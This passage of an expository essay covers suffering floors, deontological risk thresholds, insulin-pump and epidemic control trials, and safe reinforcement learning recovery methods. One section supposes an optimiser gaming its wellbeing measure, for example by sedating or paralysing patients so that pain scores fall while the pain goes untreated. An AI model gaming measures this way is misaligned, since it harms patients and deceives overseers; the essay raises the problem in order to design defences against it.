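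Another reply sets a threshold for each person's risk, so that risks to different people don't add up. Huemer objects with the example of a soldier who can end a war in several ways. Shooting one man carries a 10.1% chance of killing an innocent person. Destroying one of ten cities at random is certain to kill a million innocent people, but each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. A per-person threshold of 10% forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city. The third row of the first table shows the same problem on a much smaller scale. A designer can avoid it by adding a limit for the whole group, but then risks to different people add up again.

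Critics also call any particular threshold arbitrary. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives one from stochastic dominance, a principle of rational choice that rules out an option if some alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend. If keeping a promise is better than any ordinary good and breaking one is worse than any ordinary harm, helping dominates going to the game exactly when the chance that you promised is at least 50%.

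Tarsney's argument gives thresholds a basis, but a 50% threshold is far too high for severe suffering. The argument also depends on treating compliance with the floor as supremely valuable. If compliance merely avoids something terrible, the riskier option still offers a better chance of the highest ordinary benefit, so the safer option doesn't dominate it. Tarsney describes the approach's answer to the two-skier paradox as intuitively imperfect.

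Another defence changes how values enter the calculation. If a death counts as infinitely bad, three medicines with a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient are all equally bad. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* instead uses a lexicographic order, which compares options on the higher good first and uses lesser goods only to break ties. This ranks the medicines correctly, but it also forbids a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, because driving carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident. A shield that permits only the safest actions has the same fault.

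Smith therefore lets people ignore risks below a very low threshold, as *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) also proposes. But people could then ignore a large risk by splitting it into small ones. Suppose a visitor to a quarantine ward has an 80% chance of infection within an hour. That averages about 0.02% per second, so a visitor who ignored every risk below 0.1% could ignore the whole danger. A per-step limit on breaches has the same problem, since a designer can meet it by shortening the steps without making anyone safer.

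Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that would be too abnormal, meaning they would need too much explanation, and to use probabilities only for the rest. The visitor can't ignore catching a contagious disease in the first second, because that needs no special explanation, whereas a fatal crash on a short, sober drive would. A classical shield already works somewhat like this. The floor can be absolute against the misfortunes in the shield's model, and shortening the steps doesn't remove any misfortunes from that model.

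Huemer would give up absoluteness. If a breach that is certain to happen has a large but finite weight W, a breach with probability p has weight p × W, and neither paralysis nor the paradox of the two skiers arises. But a large enough benefit to others can then justify even a breach that is certain.

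## How well do such limits work when people's condition is measured late and with error?

The guarantees described so far assume that the system knows everyone's current condition, but real readings arrive late and contain errors. Evidence of how this affects limits that apply at every moment comes from trials of insulin pumps that try to keep blood glucose above a minimum, and from simulations of epidemics in which infections must stay below a maximum. Suffering is harder to observe than either glucose or infections.

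### Stopping insulin at the limit or before it

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the cells, so they inject it or wear a pump. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, blood glucose below 70 mg/dl, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness or death. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose about every five minutes, and some pumps use its readings to stop insulin automatically. Threshold suspension stops insulin once the reading falls to a set limit, while predictive suspension stops it when an algorithm forecasts that the reading will soon reach that limit.

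Vettoretti and Facchinetti (2019), in *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, explain that threshold suspension can shorten an episode of low glucose but cannot prevent it, because insulin already under the skin keeps working. In one study they cite, insulin in the blood peaked an hour after the dose. Someone whose glucose is at the limit and falling is therefore outside the pump's viability kernel, because the most the pump can do is stop delivering insulin. It cannot supply sugar.

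Suppose, as a simplified example, that glucose is falling by 1 mg/dl per minute. Stopping insulin has no effect for 30 minutes, and over the next 30 minutes the fall slows steadily to zero. Glucose then drops by a further 45 after the pump stops:

| Rule | Glucose when insulin stops | Lowest glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 70 | 70 | 25 |
| Stop when 80 is 30 minutes away | 110 | 65 |
| Stop when 80 is 45 minutes away | 125 | 80 |

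In early experiments, a group led by Bruce Buckingham raised volunteers' insulin in a clinic and stopped delivering it for 90 minutes whenever an algorithm predicted that their glucose would fall to about 80 mg/dL. According to Elleri, Dunger and Hovorka (2011), in *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, this prevented 56% of the lows when the algorithm predicted 30 minutes ahead and 80% when it predicted 45 minutes ahead.

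Looking further ahead also causes more false alarms, and each false alarm withholds insulin that the person needs. Buckingham's group later tested a 70-minute forecast in people's homes. Vettoretti and Facchinetti report that lows occurred on 19% of nights with the system and 26% without it, but average morning glucose was 158 with the system and 125 without it. The group then cut the forecast to 30 minutes, blocked suspension when glucose was above 230, and restarted insulin as soon as readings rose. With these changes, lows occurred on 16% of nights with the system and 30% without it, and morning glucose was 144 with the system and 133 without it. The group changed several rules at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the shorter forecast alone.

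### What the randomised trials found

The largest trial of threshold suspension is ASPIRE In-Home, reported in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013). *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1 diabetes* (Jacobsen, Sherr and colleagues, 2023) lists several trials of predictive suspension, including PROLOG, SMILE and an Australian trial in children and young adults.

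| Trial | Type of suspension | Participants | Duration | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE In-Home | Threshold | 247, aged 16 to 70 | 3 months | Pump and sensor without suspension | 1.5 night-time lows per person per week, against 2.2 |
| PROLOG | Predictive | 103, aged 6 and over | 6 weeks, each person trying both | Pump and sensor without suspension | Below 70 mg/dl for 2.6% of the time, against 3.2% |
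| Australian trial | Predictive | 169, aged 8 to 20 | 6 months | Pump and sensor without suspension | Fewer lows by day and by night |
| SMILE | Predictive | 153, aged 24 to 75 | 6 months | Same pump without a sensor | 73% fewer lows of 55 mg/dl or less, 83% fewer severe episodes |

Side effects were mild. Average glucose control did not worsen in ASPIRE or, according to Urakami (2020) in *Severe Hypoglycemia*, in the Australian trial. Nobody in ASPIRE developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin. In an earlier overnight study of predictive suspension, a few participants had mildly raised ketones, which returned to normal once insulin resumed. Manufacturers funded ASPIRE, PROLOG and SMILE.

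SMILE's comparison group had no sensor, so some of the large reduction may have come from seeing the readings and hearing the alarms, and the trial doesn't show that prediction works better than a threshold. SMILE also recruited people at high risk of severe lows, who had more to gain. Pinnaro and Tansey (2021), in *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes*, state that predictive suspension leads to less time below 70 than threshold suspension, but none of the suspension trials that Jacobsen and colleagues list compares the two directly. The case for prediction therefore rests more on the known delay of insulin and the clinic experiments than on the large trials.

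Neither type of pump prevents every breach. Habteab, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension*, analysed the SMILE data and found that someone who started with four lows a week still had about one a week on average. Pinsker, Bartee and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, observed ten adults for 20 hours and linked 5 of 59 predictive suspensions to hypoglycaemia.

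Newer pumps also raise insulin automatically when glucose is high. A 2025 meta-analysis of one such system, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, found that the system reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 0.42 percentage points overall and 0.57 at night. The meta-analysis found no clear reduction during the day, when meals and exercise make glucose harder to predict.

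Elleri and colleagues note that glucose sensors are less accurate when glucose is low or changing fast, which is when suspending insulin matters most. A sensor can also give a false low reading when pressed, for instance when the wearer sleeps on it. Buckingham's revised algorithm therefore ignores any drop of 40 mg/dl or more between consecutive readings. This avoids some needless suspensions, but the algorithm would also ignore a genuine fall of that size.

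### Acting on a predicted present

Molnár, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays*, fitted a simple model to US COVID-19 data and estimated that people appeared in the figures 11 days after infection. Over 11 days in March 2020, the number of infected people grew from a few thousand to more than a hundred thousand. A controller that treated the latest count as current would have responded to a far smaller epidemic than the real one.

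The model divides the population into people who can still catch the disease, people who are infected and people who have recovered. The action u is the strength of measures such as quarantine and social distancing, from 0 for none to 1 for complete isolation of infected people. To keep infections I below a limit I_max, the controller uses the barrier function h = I_max − I and chooses the smallest u that satisfies the barrier inequality.

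To handle the delay, the controller starts from the 11-day-old figures and runs the model forward to today, including the effect of the measures it has chosen since then. It then acts on this predicted state as if it were a measurement. If actions also take time to work, as insulin does, the controller must predict the state at the time the action takes effect (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022, *Control Barrier Functionals*).

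In a simulation starting on 1 June 2020, the controller kept infections below 200,000 while gradually relaxing its measures to zero, whereas the real United States had a second wave that summer. A second simulation kept the number of people in hospital below 40,000 and total deaths below 400,000. Hospital admissions and deaths follow infections, so u doesn't directly affect their rate of change. Molnár and colleagues therefore used a barrier similar to the high-order CBF for these two limits.

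These results come from a model, and the controller predicted with the same model that generated the epidemic. Its predictions were therefore almost perfect, which no health authority could expect. Molnár and colleagues also prove what happens when predictions are wrong. If errors change the chosen u by at most δ, infections still have a guaranteed limit, but it is higher than the intended one. In their US model, if almost everyone can still catch the disease, the guaranteed limit works out as

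α · I_max / (α − δβ),

where β = 0.33 is the daily transmission rate and α = 0.02 sets how fast the controller lets infections approach the limit. An error of 0.01 in u, which an undercount of about 28,000 infections would cause near the limit, raises the guaranteed limit from 200,000 to about 240,000. To be sure of staying below 200,000, the controller would have to aim for 167,000. With an error of 0.05, the guaranteed limit is 1.1 million, which is useless for a health service planning for 200,000.

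### Leaving room for error

A controller can also build the error into the barrier inequality. Samadi, Butler and Paré (2026), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics*, do this for several populations that infect one another. Their controller requires

(rate of change of h) − σ ≥ −α(h),

so it must satisfy the usual inequality with σ to spare. If errors never change h faster than σ, the limit holds.

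The paper compares two choices of σ. The constant margin sets σ to 0.15 everywhere. The amplified margin sets it to 0.15/√(x + 0.01), where x is the infected share of the population, so σ grows as infections become rare. Random variation matters more when there are few cases to count, and health authorities often miss cases early in an outbreak.

Samadi and colleagues simulated three connected populations, starting with 10% of one infected. The ordinary barrier kept all three below their limits until they added random noise, after which infections sometimes exceeded the limits. With either margin, the simulated infections stayed below the limits despite the noise:

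| | Limit | Peak with constant margin | Peak with amplified margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 45% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Population 2 | 35% | 32.9% | 31.9% |
| Population 3 | 40% | 39.6% | 39.1% |
| Total control effort | | 3.31 | 4.86 |

The amplified margin took 47% more effort than the constant margin and kept peaks 0.4 to 1 percentage point lower. It is larger at every infection level below 99%, so some of the extra protection comes from being stricter throughout an outbreak, not just early on.

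The simulation is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. Samadi and colleagues give a formula for how much effort is enough to keep a population below its limit even when its neighbours are at theirs. By this formula, population 3 needs 0.57 without any error and about 0.95 with the constant margin, but it had only 0.41 available. The noise also broke the theorem's assumed bound of 0.15, because its standard deviation was 1 and about 88% of the draws were larger than the bound. The margins worked in these runs, but the proof doesn't cover them. Samadi and colleagues leave reporting delays to future work, so neither epidemic paper tests late and noisy data together.

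### Measuring suffering from moment to moment

A blood test can check a glucose sensor's readings, but no similar test exists for suffering, so a wellbeing function has to be based on what people say and how they behave.

The most direct evidence is a self-report, often a rating from 0 for no pain to 10 for the worst pain imaginable. If a nurse asks every four hours, the system may be acting on a rating that is almost four hours old. Asking about the whole day afterwards doesn't fill the gap. In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (Redelmeier and Kahneman, 1996), patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and judged the whole procedure later. The later judgments mainly reflected the worst moment and the last few minutes, and the procedure's length made little difference. A system that relied on such memories could miss long periods below the floor.

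People also use the scale differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 4. This is less of a problem for a floor, which needs only one comparable point per person, than for a system that maximises total welfare, which has to compare people along the whole scale. A designer could ask each patient which rating would be unbearable and set the floor there, which fits Davies's proposal to use tolerability as the threshold. But the meaning of a person's ratings can change. After a kidney stone, someone may rate a pain 5 that they would have rated 8 a month earlier, and the system would then underestimate their suffering.

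Infants, many people with advanced dementia and unconscious patients can't give a rating. Under the International Association for the Study of Pain's 2020 definition, being unable to communicate doesn't rule out pain. For young children, clinicians often use the FLACC scale, which gives 0 to 2 points each for face, legs, activity, crying and how easily the child can be consoled. Such scales fail when illness or drugs prevent movement. Heart rate and blood pressure can rise with pain, but fever and fear raise them too.

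Diabetes shows why waiting for a complaint is risky. Urakami reports that 19% to 37% of children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes have a reduced ability to notice when their blood glucose is low. In one study, 71% of young people wearing a sensor did not respond to its night-time alarms. Suffering differs in that the person feels it, but they may still be unable to say so. In both cases, a system should treat silence as missing information and become more cautious the longer it lasts.

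### How an error margin becomes a higher floor

If a reading can overstate someone's wellbeing by up to ε, the system can be sure they are at or above the floor m only when the reading is at least m + ε. With a floor of 3 and an error of up to 2, it must keep readings at or above 5. The MiniMed 640G, the predictive pump used in SMILE, has a similar margin. Urakami explains that it stops insulin if it expects glucose to be within 20 mg/dl of the user's low limit in 30 minutes.

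Errors in the trend can matter more than errors in wellbeing. In the earlier example, with a floor of 0 and no bad nights, someone whose wellbeing is falling by 3 per step needs a wellbeing of at least 6 to avoid falling below the floor. The table shows how high the system's estimate of their present wellbeing must be when its information is worse. These figures are for a system that has a record of its past actions and uses it to bring old readings up to date.

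| Information about someone whose trend appears to be −3 | Estimated wellbeing needed |
|---|---|
| Exact and current | 6 |
| Wellbeing uncertain by 1 | 7 |
| Wellbeing and trend each uncertain by 1 | 11 |
| The same, from readings one step old | 12 |
| The same, from readings three steps old | 14 |

Uncertainty about the trend adds 4 because the true trend may be −4, in which case wellbeing falls by 10 points instead of 6 before the decline stops. Each step of delay adds 1 because the error in the trend carries over into the predicted wellbeing.

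A single margin for everyone would give the least protection to people whose suffering is hardest to measure. If adults' reports are accurate to within 1 point and observers' scores for infants to within 3, margins matched to these errors would raise a floor of 3 to 4 for adults and 6 for infants. Infants would get relief sooner, but some of it would be unnecessary, and strong painkillers have risks such as slowed breathing.

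The margin should probably also grow as a person approaches the floor, because glucose sensors are less accurate in the low range and people in agony or delirium may be unable to use a rating scale. In Samadi and colleagues' model, the amplified margin instead shrinks as infections approach the limit, because infection counts are least reliable when infections are far below it.

All these calculations need a known bound on the error. Researchers can estimate one for a glucose sensor by comparing its readings with blood tests. But they can only compare one indirect measure of suffering with another, and both may miss suffering in the same patient. A guarantee for a suffering floor would therefore depend on an assumed error bound that nobody can fully check.

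### Satisfying the measure without relieving the person

A margin covers errors up to a fixed size, but an optimiser may be able to make the errors larger. Suppose the reading is w + b, where w is the person's wellbeing and b is a bias that the system's actions can change. A shield or barrier that checks only the reading treats a rise in b the same as a rise in w. If b is easier to raise, an optimiser will raise b. With a true floor of 3 and an enforced floor of 5, someone with a wellbeing of 1 passes the check if b is 4.

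A system that learns by trial and error will repeat whatever produces good readings, even if it has no intention to deceive. It might schedule pain ratings just after each dose of painkiller, when they are most favourable. If it relies on a behavioural scale such as FLACC, it might favour a sedative that stops a patient from grimacing without relieving the pain. A paralysing drug, which also leaves the pain untreated, would bring the score close to zero.

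Hospitals have faced a related problem with human staff. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, used to base part of hospitals' pay on how patients rated their pain management. In 2016 it decided to drop those questions from the formula because of concern that they pressured staff to prescribe opioids.

An insulin pump judged only on keeping glucose above 70 mg/dL could succeed by delivering too little insulin, which would leave the wearer with dangerously high glucose. The ASPIRE trial therefore used glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the previous few months, as its main safety measure. A suffering floor would need similar checks, such as how alert patients are and whether they can still communicate.

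Preventing the optimiser from controlling the measurements would also help. Staff who don't answer to the optimiser could visit patients at random times, and patients could have an alarm that it cannot silence. The designer could also widen the error margin for patients who are sedated, paralysed or isolated, so that making someone's condition harder to measure never makes the floor easier to satisfy.

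Another defence is to combine several measures and act on the worst reading. An optimiser would then have to bias all of them to hide someone's suffering. But five independent measures that each give a false alarm 5% of the time will together give one 23% of the time. In a similar case, Buckingham's group ran five glucose forecasts at once and stopped insulin only when two or three predicted a low. If a suffering floor used the same rule, a patient whose distress showed on only one measure would get no relief.

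## What can be done once a breach is unavoidable?

Late or faulty readings and events outside the model can leave someone in a state from which every policy leads to a breach. A plain shield then has no action to permit, so its designer must set a rule in advance for what it will do. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that without such a rule, a safety filter stops producing usable outputs when the system most needs to recover. Often some policy can still bring the person back above the floor later, and the task until then is to keep the breach as small as possible.

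In the earlier example with a floor of 0, someone at w = 5 with a trend of −3 will fall below the floor whatever the system does. The first action still matters a great deal, even if the system gives full relief at every later step:

| First action | Wellbeing from now on | Lowest point | Steps in breach | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = +1 | 5, 2, 0, −1, −1, 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| u = 0 | 5, 2, −1, −3, −4, −4, −3, −1, 2 | −4 | 6 | 16 |
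| u = −1 | 5, 2, −2, −5, −7, −8, −8, −7, −5, −2, 2 | −8 | 8 | 44 |

Some common defaults wouldn't pick full relief here. Giacobbe and colleagues' shield for video games lets the agent's own choice through when it finds no safe action. Pranger and Könighofer's software permits the least risky actions, but all three actions are certain to lead to a breach, so they are equally risky and it would permit any of them. Because the probability of a breach doesn't measure its depth, the designer needs a measure of how bad a breach is.

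### Depth, duration and total shortfall

There are three natural ways to measure how bad a breach is. Depth is the furthest the person falls below the floor, duration is the number of steps they spend below it, and total shortfall is the sum of how far below it they are at each of those steps. In the table, full relief is best on all three because relief has no later drawbacks in that example. The measures rank options differently when a treatment makes someone worse before it makes them better.

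Suppose a patient has a deep abscess and no anaesthetic is available. An emergency operation would put the patient 8 units below the floor for one step and then cure them. Without it, they would be 2 units below the floor for five steps until the abscess drained by itself.

| | Operation | Untreated illness |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall at each step | 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Depth | 8 | 2 |
| Duration | 1 | 5 |
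| Total shortfall | 8 | 10 |

A system that minimises depth refuses the operation, and one that minimises duration or total shortfall performs it.

Each aim can lead to bad choices. Minimising depth would leave the patient ill for 500 steps to avoid one worse step. Minimising duration would choose one step at −100 over two steps at −1, and it gives no credit for easing the pain of someone who will be below the floor at that step anyway. Minimising total shortfall takes account of both depth and duration, but it treats one step at −8 as equal to eight steps at −1. If reducing suffering is especially valuable when the suffering is intense, as McKerlie holds, this gives deep breaches too little weight. Squaring each shortfall before adding gives 64 for the operation and 20 for the illness, and the system would then operate only if the illness were going to last more than 16 steps.

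The measures also require different information. To measure duration, we only need to know which side of the floor someone is on, and to measure depth, we only need to rank that person's states from better to worse. A total assumes that going from −1 to −2 is as bad as going from −7 to −8, which pain ratings may not support. If the patient can answer, we should therefore ask which of the two courses they prefer. Every option breaches the floor and only the patient bears the result, so their preference is a better guide than any formula.

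Whichever measure the designer picks, the system has to apply it to the whole course of events. A filter that minimises only the next step's shortfall compares the operation's 8 with the illness's 2 and blocks the operation, however long the illness will last. Suppose the illness gets worse, with shortfalls of 2, 4, 6 and then 9. The filter blocks the operation three times and allows it at the fourth step, when 8 is less than 9. The patient goes through shortfalls of 2, 4, 6 and 8, a total of 20, whereas operating at once would have kept the total to 8.

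### The minimal time of crisis

In viability theory, the time of crisis of a starting state is the shortest total time that any trajectory from that state spends outside the safe set (Doyen and Saint-Pierre, 1997, *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*). Two separate one-hour breaches count as two hours.

Their main result is that the minimal time of crisis can be calculated by solving an ordinary viability problem with one more variable. In a system that moves in steps, this variable can be a budget b, the number of steps that the person may still spend below the floor. Each step below the floor reduces b by 1, and b must never become negative. The minimal time of crisis is the smallest starting budget with which some policy can keep b from ever becoming negative.

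From w = 5 and v = −3, that budget is 2. With b = 2, only full relief keeps the rule achievable, and with b = 6 the system could also leave the trend unchanged for one step. A designer could compute a shield for the enlarged state in the usual way, and it would permit some actions where the original shield permitted none. To limit total shortfall instead, the designer would reduce b by the size of each shortfall. Adding budgets makes the model larger, since each person needs their own.

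If nothing can permanently restore the floor, the time of crisis may be infinite. *A viability analysis for a bio-economic model* (2001) uses the time of crisis as an indicator of overfishing and identifies cases in which the damage is irreversible.

Returning to the viability kernel as fast as possible is a different aim from minimizing time below the floor. The return time includes every step before the person reaches the kernel, even steps at which they are above the floor but bound to fall below it later. For example, a patient who has to come off a painkiller might get through withdrawal in 4 days by stopping at once, with all 4 below the floor. Tapering the dose might take 10 days, with only 2 below the floor. Stopping at once is then the fastest return, but tapering gives the shortest crisis. According to lecture slides by Bayen (2016), the two aims coincide when the safe set is itself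 viable. Everyone who gets back above the floor can then be kept there.

*About the minimal time crisis problem in the prey-predator Lotka-Volterra model* studies this problem in a standard model of two species whose numbers rise and fall in cycles. The controller can change the predators' death rate, and the system is in crisis whenever the prey population is below a threshold. The trajectory with the least time in crisis is not necessarily the one that reaches the kernel soonest. *Viability analysis and minimal time problems for the Lotka-Volterra prey-predator model* adds that, for a large set of starting points, the policy that minimises crisis time spends less time below the threshold than the fastest return to the kernel does.

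These results assume the model is right. If a new misfortune could occur before the patient reaches the kernel, the fastest return has an advantage because it shortens the time the patient is unprotected. A slow taper exposes the patient to ten days of possible complications.

A simple rule sometimes achieves the minimal time of crisis. *Penalty function method for the minimal time crisis problem* (Boumaza, Bayen and Rapaport, 2021) describes a "myopic" strategy, which moves as fast as possible outside the safe set and as slowly as possible inside it. This strategy is optimal in the paper's two examples, where a point travels round a circle and the controller can change its speed but not its route. In the wellbeing example the controller can change the route, and a system that doesn't act on the trend until the floor is broken does badly. From w = 5 and v = −3, wellbeing under that system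 falls to −7, and the person spends 8 steps in breach with a total shortfall of 36. If relief starts at once, the person spends 2 steps in breach with a total shortfall of 2.

Boumaza and colleagues mainly address a difficulty in computing the minimum time in crisis. Time in crisis jumps as soon as the state crosses the boundary, and the standard conditions for an optimal trajectory don't allow such jumps. They replace the jump with a steep slope, so that a very slight breach counts for only part of its duration, and prove that the solutions approach the true one as the slope steepens. For a suffering floor, a moderate slope might be preferable, since the floor's exact position is partly arbitrary and a breach of 0.01 should count for less than a breach of 5.

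### Shields that hand back control

Early work on shields also promised recovery within a fixed number of steps, but this meant ending the shield's override, not ending a breach. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the k-stabilising shield, which may override the controller for at most k consecutive steps when the controller makes an error that could lead to a violation. The safety rule holds throughout. If k is 3, the controller therefore regains control within three steps, but k does not limit how long someone could be in agony.

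In one of Bloem and colleagues' examples, a controller runs the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never both be green, and both must be red before the green passes from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield can leave only the farm road green or turn both lights red. Either could be what the controller should have chosen, so the shield tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. If the controller makes another error during the recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits the size of its changes.

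For some systems no such k exists. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, found this when they planned missions for a surveillance drone. One rule requires the drone to leave a dangerous zone within two time steps. If the operator tells it to stay, the shield sends it to a point outside, but the planning software keeps issuing commands as if the drone were still in the zone. The next command may be impossible from the drone's actual position, so the shield has to override that one too, and with unlucky commands the overrides can continue forever.

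Humphrey and colleagues' admissible shields drop the fixed limit on how long an override may last. If the shield can guarantee that the override will end within some number of steps, it does so. Otherwise, it picks the correction that could end the override soonest if the controller's later actions allow it. It can also handle further errors during recovery. In the drone study, they could construct admissible shields where no k-stabilising shield existed.

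Neither kind helps directly once a breach is unavoidable, because both need a rule that the system can still keep. The designer could supply a weaker rule for the emergency. For someone at w = 5 with a trend of −3, it might allow at most two consecutive steps below the floor and nothing below −1. Full relief is the only first action that meets this rule. The weaker rule has to lapse as soon as the person is back in the kernel. Otherwise an optimiser could use it to let everyone dip below the floor for two steps at a time.

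The drone's problem would also arise in a hospital. If the shield keeps a nurse at one bedside but the scheduler keeps planning as if the nurse had moved to another ward, later assignments will be wrong and the shield will have to override those too. The scheduler therefore needs a record of what was actually done.

### Learning to recover

A system that learns by trial and error also needs a goal for when a breach is unavoidable. Yu and colleagues' method minimises the depth of the breach, meaning the worst future violation. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) object in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this does not guarantee that the system will return to safety, even when it could.

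A system that minimises only the depth of a breach may leave a person below the floor even when it could bring them back. In the wellbeing example, after full relief from w = 5 and v = −3, the person reaches −1 with a steady trend. More relief would then bring them back above the floor, and no relief would leave them at −1 forever. The worst future shortfall is 1 in both cases, so the two options score the same. Ganai and colleagues add that minimising depth makes learning harder. An improvement at any moment other than the worst leaves the measure unchanged, so the learner gets no credit for it.

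The RESPO method minimises the discounted sum of violations when a violation is unavoidable. Inside the kernel, it maximises reward on condition that no violation occurs. If any policy can get back to the kernel in finitely many steps, the optimal policy under this objective provably does so too, with the smallest possible discounted sum of violations. The proof applies when each action has only one possible result and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

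The condition on the discount factor matters because, if the factor is too low, the system can leave someone below the floor forever. Suppose the patient with the abscess will stay 2 below the floor at every step until someone operates. The total discounted shortfall is 2/(1 − γ) if no one ever operates and 8 if someone operates now. With γ = 0.9, never operating gives a shortfall of 20, so the system operates. With γ = 0.7, it gives about 6.7, so the system never operates. Shorter steps require a discount factor closer to 1.

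When outcomes are uncertain, RESPO estimates φ, the probability that even the safest policy will lead to a violation. It weights reward by 1 − φ and avoiding violations by φ, and adds a separate penalty on violations that it adjusts during training. At φ = 0.9, reward still has a weight of 0.1, so a large enough gain elsewhere could in principle justify a deeper or longer breach. A designer who wants relief to take strict priority in an emergency would have to change this weighting.

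Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on simulated robots and vehicles, which had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles or obeying speed limits. It generally earned the highest reward of the safety methods with few violations, and in one task it had none. Where another safety method earned more, it had several times as many violations. For example, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more in a task with buttons to press among moving obstacles, but had over three times the violations. An otherwise unchanged version of RESPO that minimised the worst violation instead of the sum also had a very high total. This is good evidence that minimising the depth of breaches can leave a large total. But RESPO is built to minimise that total, and the comparison doesn't show which method has the shallower breaches.

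The guarantee of recovery applies to the best possible policy, but the training procedure is proven to converge only to a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve. Ganai and colleagues also leave open how to limit violations during training.

More recent work has not settled on total shortfall. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, return to depth, but they separate safety from reward. One neural network pursues the task, and another corrects its actions. The correcting network learns to minimise

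‖a − a_prop‖² + λ · max(0, Q(a) + δ),

where a_prop is the proposed action, Q(a) is the predicted worst violation after action a, δ is a safety margin and λ is a large weight. If some action is safe, the result is close to the smallest correction that makes the proposal safe. If none is, the second term dominates, and the filter chooses an action close to the least harmful one. It therefore needs no separate emergency mode and no detector to decide when to switch.

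Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on a moving object with the same structure as the wellbeing example. When a violation was unavoidable, the filter braked at once, and the average depth of the violation matched that of the optimal controller. They also trained a simulated humanoid robot to keep clear of an area representing a person while being pushed. When the push was too strong, the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the area. It stayed out in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best barrier filter and 21.5% with no filter. In the runs where every method failed, it intruded least on average, by 0.153 against 0.165 for the next best method, a small difference given how much the runs varied.

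These tests don't measure how long the violations lasted. In the first test, the reward is highest outside the safe set, so a system that limits only depth could earn more by staying there. FAITH's formula has no term that penalises this. If two actions have the same predicted depth, the filter picks the one closer to the proposal. If a person is held at −1 and an optimiser proposes using the relief elsewhere, the filter would allow it. A simple remedy is to minimise depth first and break ties by minimising total shortfall, although this would still rule out the abscess operation. Zhang and colleagues state that their controller has no formal guarantee because of discounting, the finite λ and learning errors.

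*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also minimises the worst future violation when a breach is unavoidable. The method learns from existing records, so training causes no new breaches.

### Why slack alone may not bring recovery

Predictive filters take another approach. At each step they plan N steps ahead, apply the first action of the plan and then plan again. With a strict floor, no acceptable plan exists once a breach is unavoidable. Engineers therefore often add a slack variable ξ_i for each planned step i, which turns the floor into

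w_i ≥ m − ξ_i, with ξ_i ≥ 0.

In the simple version that Wabersich and Zeilinger describe, the system first finds the smallest total slack that any plan needs. It then considers only plans that use no more slack than this, and picks the action closest to the optimiser's proposal. A plan always exists. If the system can keep someone above the floor, the slack for that person is zero and nothing changes.

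But this doesn't ensure that the person ever recovers. Suppose the system plans three steps ahead for the patient who stays 2 below the floor until someone operates. Three steps of illness need a total slack of 6 and the operation needs 8, so the system postpones the operation. At the next step it compares the same numbers and postpones it again. Wabersich and Zeilinger also point out that the total slack may not shrink even if every plan ends safely, because when a planned breach is still some steps away, continuing the old plan needs as much slack at the next step as before.

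Their remedy has two parts. One is a heavy penalty if the plan ends outside a set of states that the designer knows to be safe. A control barrier function measures how far outside the set the plan ends. If the untreated patient ends the plan 2 short of the set and the penalty's weight is 2, the penalty adds 4 to the 6 already counted against the illness. The total is 10, and the system operates on the patient.

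The other part makes the planned floor slightly higher for later steps:

w_i ≥ m + Δ_i − ξ_i, where Δ_0 = 0 and Δ_i grows with i.

Suppose Δ_i is 0.1 × i, and the plan has someone 1 below the floor three steps from now. This counts as a shortfall of 1.3. One step later, the same moment is two steps away, so it counts as 1.2. Keeping the old plan therefore reduces the total, and a better plan can only reduce it further.

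If the penalty on the end of the plan is large enough, the smallest achievable total becomes a barrier function that also works outside its safe set, where the total falls at every step. Wellbeing doesn't have to rise at every step, so the system can still choose a treatment that hurts before it helps, such as an operation. A rule that required immediate improvement would forbid that treatment.

The guarantee mainly requires that the person start within a bounded region around the safe set, that the model be accurate, and that no further disturbance occur. Even then, the state only approaches the safe set, with no deadline for reaching it. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method in simulation on a small unstable system and on a car that had drifted too far from the centre of its lane. All the simulated paths from the edge of the region returned to the safe set.

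Solving two planning problems at every step takes a lot of computation. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate the smallest total in advance, so the system needs to look only one step ahead when it acts. The paper also proves that when the estimate is imperfect and disturbances continue, the state still moves towards the safe set but may end up only near it, at a distance that depends on the size of the errors. Someone could therefore stay slightly below a suffering floor for good, so the designer would have to aim for a higher one.

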